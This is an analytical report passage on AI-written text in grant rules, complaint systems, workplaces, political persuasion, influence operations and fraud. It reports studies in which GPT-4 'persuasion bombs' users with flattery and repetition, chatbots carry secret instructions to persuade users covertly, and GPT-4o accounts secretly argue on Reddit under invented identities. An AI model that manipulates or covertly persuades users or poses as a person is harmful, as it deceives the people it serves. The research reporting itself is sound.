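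NIH's other new rule is harder to apply fairly. The agency won't treat an application that AI has "substantially developed" as the applicant's original ideas, and it may cut off funding if it detects AI use after making an award. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the university's investigators to certify that they have complied. The rule is about where ideas came from, but detection software can examine only the wording. A scientist who had the idea herself and used AI to put it into good English could therefore look the same as one who asked AI for both. This burden falls most heavily on honest people who write in a second language.

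arXiv's penalty for careless AI use has a better target. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked LLM output, but arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors can use all the writing help they want if they check the result. The rule will miss weak papers whose authors removed these traces. arXiv's demand for prior peer review catches more, but it delays good surveys along with bad ones and passes the reading on to journals and conferences, whose reviewers face the same flood.

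The CFPB now requires people who create an account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and it plans to check postal addresses too. These identity checks make it harder to invent complainants or to use someone's name without their knowledge. They do much less to stop a credit repair firm from filing hundreds of complaints for real clients, who can confirm their own phone numbers. They may also exclude people who share a phone or have no fixed address.

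The CFPB's rule on credit reports could do more harm. Consumers must dispute an error with the credit agency before complaining to the CFPB. Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* reports that the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the agency indicates that the consumer skipped this step. About 90% of complainants say they had already disputed the error, and by 2024 Experian's records matched this. But Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Equifax's complainants are unlikely to be so much less truthful than Experian's, so the difference probably lies in how the agencies keep or search their records. The CFPB could therefore drop a consumer's complaint because the company she is complaining about keeps poor records.

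The credit agencies have a real grievance. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes credit repair firms using automated disputes to clog investigations and get accurate but unfavourable entries removed. Consumer advocates reply that no law requires people to go to the credit agency first, and one told Americans for Financial Reform that the change looked like an attempt to stifle complaints. The bureau has other reasons to want fewer complaints. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut its complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

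Fees would discourage mass submissions more directly. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, writing 20,000 comments of 200 words costs less than $5, so even a $1 fee for each would multiply the sender's bill by more than 4,000. But the fee would deter some residents more than an organised campaign that can raise $20,000. A shop can avoid this problem by accepting product reviews only from people who bought the product. Honest customers have already paid, while someone faking reviews has to buy the product for each one, unless the seller secretly refunds him.

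Interviews test whether a scientist understands her own proposal, and make the most sense for a few finalists. But they again put applicants who work in a second language at a disadvantage, because those who used AI to write fluently can't rely on it when they speak.

Shin and colleagues suggest building AI writing help into the CFPB's complaint form and auditing whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. If everyone had the same help, people who write badly would be at less of a disadvantage, and companies would have less reason to judge a complaint by its style. The form could also ask for dates, amounts and documents, which a company can check against its own records.

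## Workplace studies: AI-written explanations and advice inside organisations

A company can check the dates and amounts in a customer's complaint against its own records. A manager often has no similar records when she asks why a project is late or why sales should rise next year. She employs people partly because they know more about the work than she does, so she relies on forecasts, project reports, self-assessments and recommendations that she can only partly check.

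Some of these are strategic explanations, which the writer chose for their effect on the reader and not because they best describe what happened. A strategic explanation may contain nothing false, and the writer may believe it.

### One budget request, several true explanations

Suppose the head of a five-person customer support team wants money for a sixth post. The team received 1,000 requests for help in each of January, February and March, then 1,600 in April, 1,500 in May and 1,100 in June. A faulty software update caused 1,100 of the requests between April and June, and engineers have since fixed it. The team's costs have not changed. The team head could write:

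- to the chief executive, who cares about growth: "Requests rose by 40% last quarter."
- to the head of personnel, who worries about people leaving: "Each of us handled 280 requests a month last quarter, up from 200."
- to the finance director, who cares about efficiency: "We cut the cost of each request by 29% last quarter."

All three statements are true, but they leave out the faulty update. Without it, the team would have received 3,100 requests that quarter, only 3% more than in the previous quarter. A finance director who wanted to refuse could be just as selective by citing only the 31% fall in requests between April and June.

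With an LLM, the team head can easily send all three instead of one memo to everyone. A monthly breakdown of requests by cause would reveal the problem, but only if the finance director thinks to ask for it.

### Challenging an answer in the chat

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When they questioned the answer, GPT-4 repeated it with more statistics. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged again, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

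*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because it includes people who never challenged the model. The logs show which tactics GPT-4 used. To measure how far the tactics changed decisions, researchers would need to compare these consultants with others whose chatbot replied neutrally. Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If there is no correct answer, defending a recommendation may be reasonable.

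Newer models also tend to keep their answers while sounding agreeable. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to simulated users who objected with remarks such as "That's baseless." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim, so a user who assumes an apology means a correction will often be wrong.

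On factual questions, the models were usually right to keep their claims, because about 96% of their first answers were correct and the objections offered no evidence. The share of replies in which a model abandoned its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Each simulated user objected only once, so the experiment can't show whether newer models argue harder under repeated questioning, as GPT-4 did.

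*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that repeated pressure could change a model's decision. The same argument changed the decision in about 10% more cases when it came from a senior clinician than when it came from a medical student. A plausible opinion made up by the researchers could also lead a model to abandon a correct decision.

Objecting to an answer in the chat is therefore a poor way to test it, because the AI may repeat a wrong answer or retract a right one. A senior manager who mentions her view may get the same view back.

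### How explanations affect belief

People might learn which advisers to distrust if they find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In one, 123 students discussed with GPT-4.5 five questions about science, logic and probability, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer.

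Students switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 80% if it had been right half the time. Even when it had been wrong all four times, 61% switched, compared with about 40% who would have done so by chance. Students accepted false answers at least as readily as true ones. They also couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two about equally likely.

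People who got no feedback did not learn which model to trust. In their summary of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who saw the correct answers followed a reliable model 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. People who never saw the answers followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Organisations often give feedback late or not at all. It may take a year to find out that a sales forecast was wrong, and by then the market has changed too. An investor who turns down a clothing brand may never learn how it would have done as part of her company.

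An explanation can make an AI's false verdict more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half also saw a reason written by GPT-3. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. A false verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

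Deceptive explanations also shifted beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They weren't necessarily better arguments. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so an honest explanation can't change the rating as much. The researchers had also filtered GPT-3's output for quality. People believed false headlines less when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict, but those who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to fool.

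Headlines are very different from business decisions, and GPT-3 is a very old model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and a task closer to office work. The study asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

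The explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often but did not measurably improve their accuracy, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Neutral explanations increased reliance the most, while the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. A manager who watches for overtly persuasive language may therefore miss the explanations most likely to influence her. These explanations supported the model's actual predictions, unlike those in the headline experiment, so an explanation can lead people to accept errors even when nobody intends to deceive them.

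### The penalty for admitting AI use

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that this happened consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The tasks ranged from communication to data analysis and art, and the roles included supervisor, subordinate and professor. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. It made no difference whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory.

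Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use. Hiding it may still seem worthwhile, because exposure is uncertain. A worker who cares only about her colleagues' trust will hide her AI use if

chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through admission.

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission does, for example, hiding AI use loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Many workers do hide it. University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a representative survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% said they had avoided revealing AI use and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. The true shares may be higher, since people who hide AI use from colleagues may also hide it from a survey.

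Managers face the same penalty when they write to staff. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman. Respondents thought AI-assisted emails looked professional, but they questioned the trustworthiness of managers who used AI for more than light help with routine messages. According to PsyPost, they were more forgiving when they imagined using AI themselves. The emails were hypothetical, and an employee who has worked with a manager for years has better evidence of whether the manager cares. AI help can weaken a message of thanks or sympathy more than it weakens a reminder about a meeting, as with the apologies that Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss.

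Fear of looking bad can also make people work less well. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the US to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that a good evaluation could lead to a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and they performed worse. They knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be with AI, but they feared that relying on it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. Others may indeed hold AI use against them, as *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that people will give up some of their own money to punish AI users.

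*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using LLMs for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, and that making AI use visible may have limited this effect. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show how often people actually stopped asking. If the effect is real, organisations have a reason to encourage workers to disclose their AI use, even though workers who disclose it may be trusted less.

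### Poor AI work passed to colleagues

People who receive an AI-written report may have to do the work that its sender skipped. In September 2025, BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed full-time US desk workers online about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. BetterUp reports that 40% had received some in the past month and that each case took about two hours to sort out. Workers estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. Among managers, 54% had received it, compared with 38.5% of non-managers.

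The Decoder adds that about half of the respondents thought senders less creative, capable or reliable than before, and 42% trusted them less.

BetterUp's survey measures what recipients believed about the work they were sent. Some of what they called workslop may have been ordinary bad work by people, since recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter experiment could not pick out AI-assisted letters. Without a figure from before LLMs, no one can say how much the total amount of bad work has grown. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 people in one account and 1,150 in another. It puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. If the $186 applied to every employee, the annual total would be about $22 million, so the figures agree only if it applies to the 40% who received workslop. The average over all employees would then be about $74 a month.

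### Checks that make cheap explanations useful

Cheap explanations can also improve decisions. A manager can ask an LLM to set out the assumptions behind a recommendation, suggest alternatives and make the case against it, all of which used to require an adviser's time. Even an explanation that does nothing to help people spot errors can be worth having if the advice is usually right. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. Taking both figures at face value, if a share *a* of the advice is correct, explanations change the share of correct decisions by

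4.7*a* − 2.3(1 − *a*) percentage points.

This is positive whenever more than a third of the advice is correct. But the formula assumes the explanations come from an adviser with no stake in the decision. The head of the support team would write a persuasive memo whether or not the team needed a sixth person, so the finance director can't assume such memos are usually right.

Someone judging an AI's answer might do better with arguments for and against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right.

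| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures the AI's full reasoning helped just as much, and every kind of explanation did better than none. The two-sided version did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes are serious. But with only 25 people in each group, the 7-point difference from the group that saw no explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points.

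Prior knowledge seems to have mattered more. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. The first group could check the answer against something the AI had not written. A manager who lacks that knowledge can look for other independent evidence, which the finance director could get from the monthly breakdown of support requests. Randazzo and colleagues similarly advise professionals to check facts outside the chat.

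They also recommend "judge agents", LLMs that criticise the output of other LLMs. With only the team head's memo, a judge agent could flag the possibility that the rise in requests was temporary, but it would need the support records to check. It should also work from those records without first being given the team head's interpretation, because a made-up opinion easily swayed the models in the clinical study.

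The finance director could also ask the team head for a forecast, such as 1,400 requests a month by December, and compare it with what happens. The result would come too late for this year's budget, but it would give her some of the feedback that people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed in order to learn whom to trust. The team head would also have less to gain from a misleading memo next year.

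## Persuasion outside the laboratory: ordinary chatbot use, influence campaigns and fraud

Researchers pay people to listen to a chatbot's arguments, and a finance director has to read her staff's memos, but most people who open a chatbot want help with something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet. A company that wanted to change their opinions would have to work its arguments into those conversations, and doing this clumsily attracts attention. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a more discreet chatbot could change people's minds.

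### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled to use a chatbot service built for the study. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads, much as commercial chatbots do. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight:

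- **Covert persuasion:** 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- **Control:** 1,106 people had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- **Open persuasion:** 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

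The covert chatbot could bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on something related, such as jobs or taxes, and then at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. They paid all participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

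| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support or opposition to $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect may be zero. It passed the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, but its 95% confidence interval just touches zero, and the researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys.

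### Why so little of the persuasion worked

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income (UBI) to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, still only 60% of the covert group had seen a mention of UBI, and it came up in just 3.4% of the group's conversations.

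If the instructions affected only people who saw a mention, the average effect on those people was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 SD,

or about 0.06. Kalla and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it had been told to argue. The instructions raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. Both figures are less than a fifth of 0.36. If missed exposure were the whole explanation, reaching 60% of people would have produced an effect of 0.60 × 0.36, or 0.22 SD, more than six times what the researchers found.

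Another likely cause is that the mentions were brief. The sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Earlier experiments found that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information, and a passing remark leaves little room for it. But people who saw the covert argument saw it in 2.7 conversations on average, so many of them read perhaps 150 words about UBI in total, spread over weeks and in conversations about something else.

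Some of the covert argument's effect had probably also worn off by the time of the survey. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI a month before the survey. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open UBI conversation had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, only twice the estimate for people who heard the covert argument. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small.

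The experiment provides only weak evidence on whether more persuasive conversations would have moved opinions further. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. If every conversation had the same effect, the extra ones would have added only about 0.03 SD, too little for this experiment to detect.

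### When users raise the subject themselves

The effect was much larger in a preliminary trial on the same service. Kalla and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, without telling them that it had been instructed either to play up social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After nine weeks the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

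Covert instructions therefore worked several times better when the conversation was already about the relevant subject. Few people discuss politics with chatbots. The researchers cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. By contrast, a customer who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy has already raised the subject. In the e-book study, every reader had come to choose a book, and hidden persuasion doubled the share who chose a sponsored one. The effect of 0.034 SD is therefore a poor guide to how much a biased shopping assistant could influence purchases.

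Small effects can also be worth more to a shop than to a political campaign, because a shop profits from every extra sale, while a one-point shift in an election matters only if the vote is close.

Covert persuasion may also lose a company some goodwill. The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, so the instructions changed people's view of the chatbot more than their view of UBI. But the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. Participants were paid for their conversations, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary customers would have left.

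The experiment tested a single issue that few people care much about. Kalla and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues, and paying participants probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would have had in ordinary use. On the other hand, a company could train a model specifically to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. This chatbot had only a paragraph of instructions telling it to be discreet. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more wary.

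### The missing effects in politics

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's superhuman persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The essay covers politics and social media, and relies heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of this. Republicans still lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have outperformed the polls.

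A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli attributes the contrast with the studies to their participants, who volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source.

The election results are weak evidence about how well AI persuades. Most of the money went on advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections, and an advertisement made more cheaply with AI isn't necessarily more convincing. There was also no control group, and Democrats may have outperformed the polls for reasons that outweighed any effect of the advertisements.

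Even very persuasive chatbots could have gone unnoticed in the elections. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and the conversation changes the votes of 21% of those who reply, the same shift as in the open UBI conversation. The campaign would change about 3,600 votes, equal to 0.36% of the people texted. Nobody could detect an effect that small when the polls were wrong by four points. The election results are evidence against AI having swung the electorate by a large amount, but not against its ability to persuade people who reply.

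That fits Simon's account, published two months earlier, which says that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The evidence that attention is hard to get is strong. Hardly anyone replied to the campaign's texts, and paid invitations to use a free chatbot did no better.

There is less evidence that settled views are the greater obstacle. The open UBI conversation moved people with stronger opinions somewhat less, but this result disappeared when Kalla and colleagues excluded people who had started neutral. They also cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which believers often hold firmly, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Simon notes that the same bottlenecks limit good uses of AI persuasion. For example, a chatbot can talk someone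 out of a conspiracy theory only if that person is willing to use it.

Influence campaigns may also lose some of AI's persuasive advantage when they use fake accounts that pose as humans and post short comments. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, apparently because they saw little chance of changing its mind, and so they rehearsed fewer reasons for their own view. The advantage of being seen as an AI disappeared when people received a single message that they couldn't answer.

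### Replies to the sceptics

In sales trials, shop chatbots increased real customers' spending, which is the clearest counterexample to a general claim that AI persuasion fails outside studies. Tadepalli's argument doesn't cover sales, but evidence from elections is not a sound basis for conclusions about how cheap persuasion affects markets. A customer with a question gives the chatbot her attention and can benefit from the answer.

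Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, suggests that most persuasion benefits both sides, because the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that would benefit you both and show them true evidence that it would. Binder compares such a persuader to a dealer who makes it easier for people to buy and sell shares and takes a small cut. If Binder is right, looking for changed votes and fake accounts will miss much of what AI persuasion does, because people who gain from a suggestion have little reason to complain about it.

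*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts in political and personal arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for a similar task, GPT-4o ranked only at about the 78th percentile. The secret accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so some of their success may have come from lies that a laboratory study would not allow.

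This shows that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment. But users of that forum have asked for counterarguments and are willing to read them, so it doesn't show whether AI can get the attention of people who haven't. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. This much broader ability includes building relationships and holding the attention of large audiences, as well as winning typed conversations, in which AI beat canvassers and champion debaters.

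### What influence campaigns have reached

Tadepalli also points to the poor results of foreign influence campaigns, citing OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024. None of its five campaigns scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to rate campaigns from 1 to 6. Some of the campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI concluded that the campaigns had not gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models.

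Several later campaigns did little better. OpenAI (2025) described one whose main account on X, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers. The campaign's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared them or the media had cited them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts that probably originated in China. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that a campaign against American data centres scored only 1.

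Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went much further. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives these ratings:

| Campaign | Main activity | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | Fake research centre, forged documents and impersonation in Latin America | 5 |
| Iranian | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
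| Iranian | Batches of social media comments | 2 |

The 5 was the highest rating OpenAI had ever given in its reports, so the 2024 report no longer supports the claim that these campaigns always fail. But AI-written argument contributed little to the Russian campaign's reach. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In these, they said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

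This was mainly impersonation, and it stirred up a quarrel that already existed. The politician's reaction shows that the story spread, but doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operatives also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their accounts of their success are unreliable. ChatGPT did help them write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but much of the fake research centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

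AI writing seems to have mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and to write pitches to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago.

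An editor who receives a well-written pitch from a stranger is now in much the same position as an employer reading a cover letter. To find out whether the writer is a working journalist, she needs something beyond the pitch, such as a phone call or a published record she can check. Some outlets check very little. One of the false journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, where anyone can publish without prior review.

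Placing an article in an outlet also makes it easier to get attention, because the outlet already has readers who trust it. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. False institutions can also help campaigns gain attention and trust. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community.

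### What a successful covert campaign would leave behind

Threat reports cover only the campaigns that investigators catch, and those may not be typical. Suppose there are 100 campaigns and 20 succeed. If investigators catch half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, their records will contain 40 failures and two successes. About 5% of the recorded campaigns will have succeeded, compared with 20% of all campaigns.

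The records could also overstate how well covert influence works, because journalists and researchers are more likely to notice a campaign that reaches millions of people than an account with no followers. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns succeed, and investigators catch half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. Then 10 of the 18 known campaigns will be successes, and covert influence will look far more effective than it is. No one knows in which direction the actual records are biased.

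A moderately successful campaign can last more than a year. The Iranian campaign's earliest known article appeared in July 2025, some 15 months before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI found the campaign because the operators used ChatGPT. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have had their conversations to examine.

The lack of evidence counts against some claims more than others. If covert AI messages had moved national opinion by ten points, many people would probably have noticed, because pollsters measure opinion constantly and a campaign that large would need a great many messages. A campaign that persuaded a few editors or officials would not show up in polls. The Breakout Scale measures how far campaigns spread, so even a complete list of them would not show how many people changed their minds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people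 who saw the material with similar people who did not.

### Fraud and AI's share of the losses

Political campaigns need to persuade a lot of people, while a fraudster can make money from very few. A message is worth sending if

chance of success × gain from each victim > cost of each message.

Suppose each victim loses $500. If writing a message costs 21 cents, as it would at the wages paid in Myanmar's scam compounds, the fraudster needs one victim for every 2,400 messages to cover the cost of writing. With GPT-6 Luna, the fraudster would need only one for every two million or so. Delivering messages and collecting money also cost something, so the fraudster would need more victims than these figures suggest. But fraud can still be profitable at a response rate far too low to help an election campaign, and AI also makes it cheaper to continue conversations with people who reply.

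OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone, and had not built a new kind of fraud around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the scams and influence campaigns it covers all used AI-generated content but differed greatly in what they achieved, which suggests that much depends on who sends the content and how.

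Controlled studies show that AI can deceive people under some conditions. False explanations from GPT-3 made people more likely to believe false headlines, and the invented identities on Reddit did not stop users from changing their minds. But changing someone's opinion is very different from getting them to send money. To estimate fraud losses from these findings, one would also need to know how many people receive fraudulent messages, how many would have fallen for a version written by a person, and how often banks stop the payment.

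Official loss figures can't fill this gap because they depend heavily on reports from victims, who know how much money they lost but usually not whether the fraudster used AI. Even professional recruiters could not pick out AI-assisted cover letters, so a frightened customer is unlikely to recognise AI writing in a fake email from her bank. A count of reports that mention AI will therefore miss cases where the victim didn't suspect it and include some where the victim suspected it wrongly.

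Knowing exactly which frauds involved AI would not be enough to work out how much of the loss AI caused. Suppose fraud losses were $100 million a year before LLMs and $110 million afterwards, and AI wrote the messages in 80% of the later cases by value. AI was then involved in $88 million of losses. But if nothing else had changed, it caused only the extra $10 million, or about 9% of the total, because the gangs would have stolen the rest anyway with messages written by people. In reality, payment systems, policing and the number of victims who come forward also change, so the rise in losses doesn't measure AI's share either.

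Investigators could better estimate how much AI adds to fraud gangs' takings by using records seized from the gangs. If some gangs adopted AI earlier than others, investigators could compare their takings before and after adoption. However, the gangs that adopted it first may also have been growing fastest, in which case the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

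## Tests of labels and provenance records

A fake bank email is dangerous because the bank didn't send it, whether or not AI wrote it. Engineers have built tools that can show where a message came from, whether AI produced it, or whether a real person sent it. None of these tools checks whether the message is true, whether the sender left something out, or whether someone paid for it.

### Signed provenance records

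A provenance record is information attached to content that states who or what made it and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Suppose the laptop shop publishes a brochure as a file with a C2PA record:

1. The shop's software calculates a hash of the brochure, a short string of characters that is in practice unique to that content. Changing "fourteen hours" to "fifteen hours" would produce a completely different hash.
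2. The software adds statements about the brochure, such as which program made it and whether AI generated any of it.
3. The software signs the hash and the statements with a private key, a secret number that only the shop holds. A certificate from an outside company links the matching public key to the shop's name.
4. The customer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that it trusts the company that issued the certificate.

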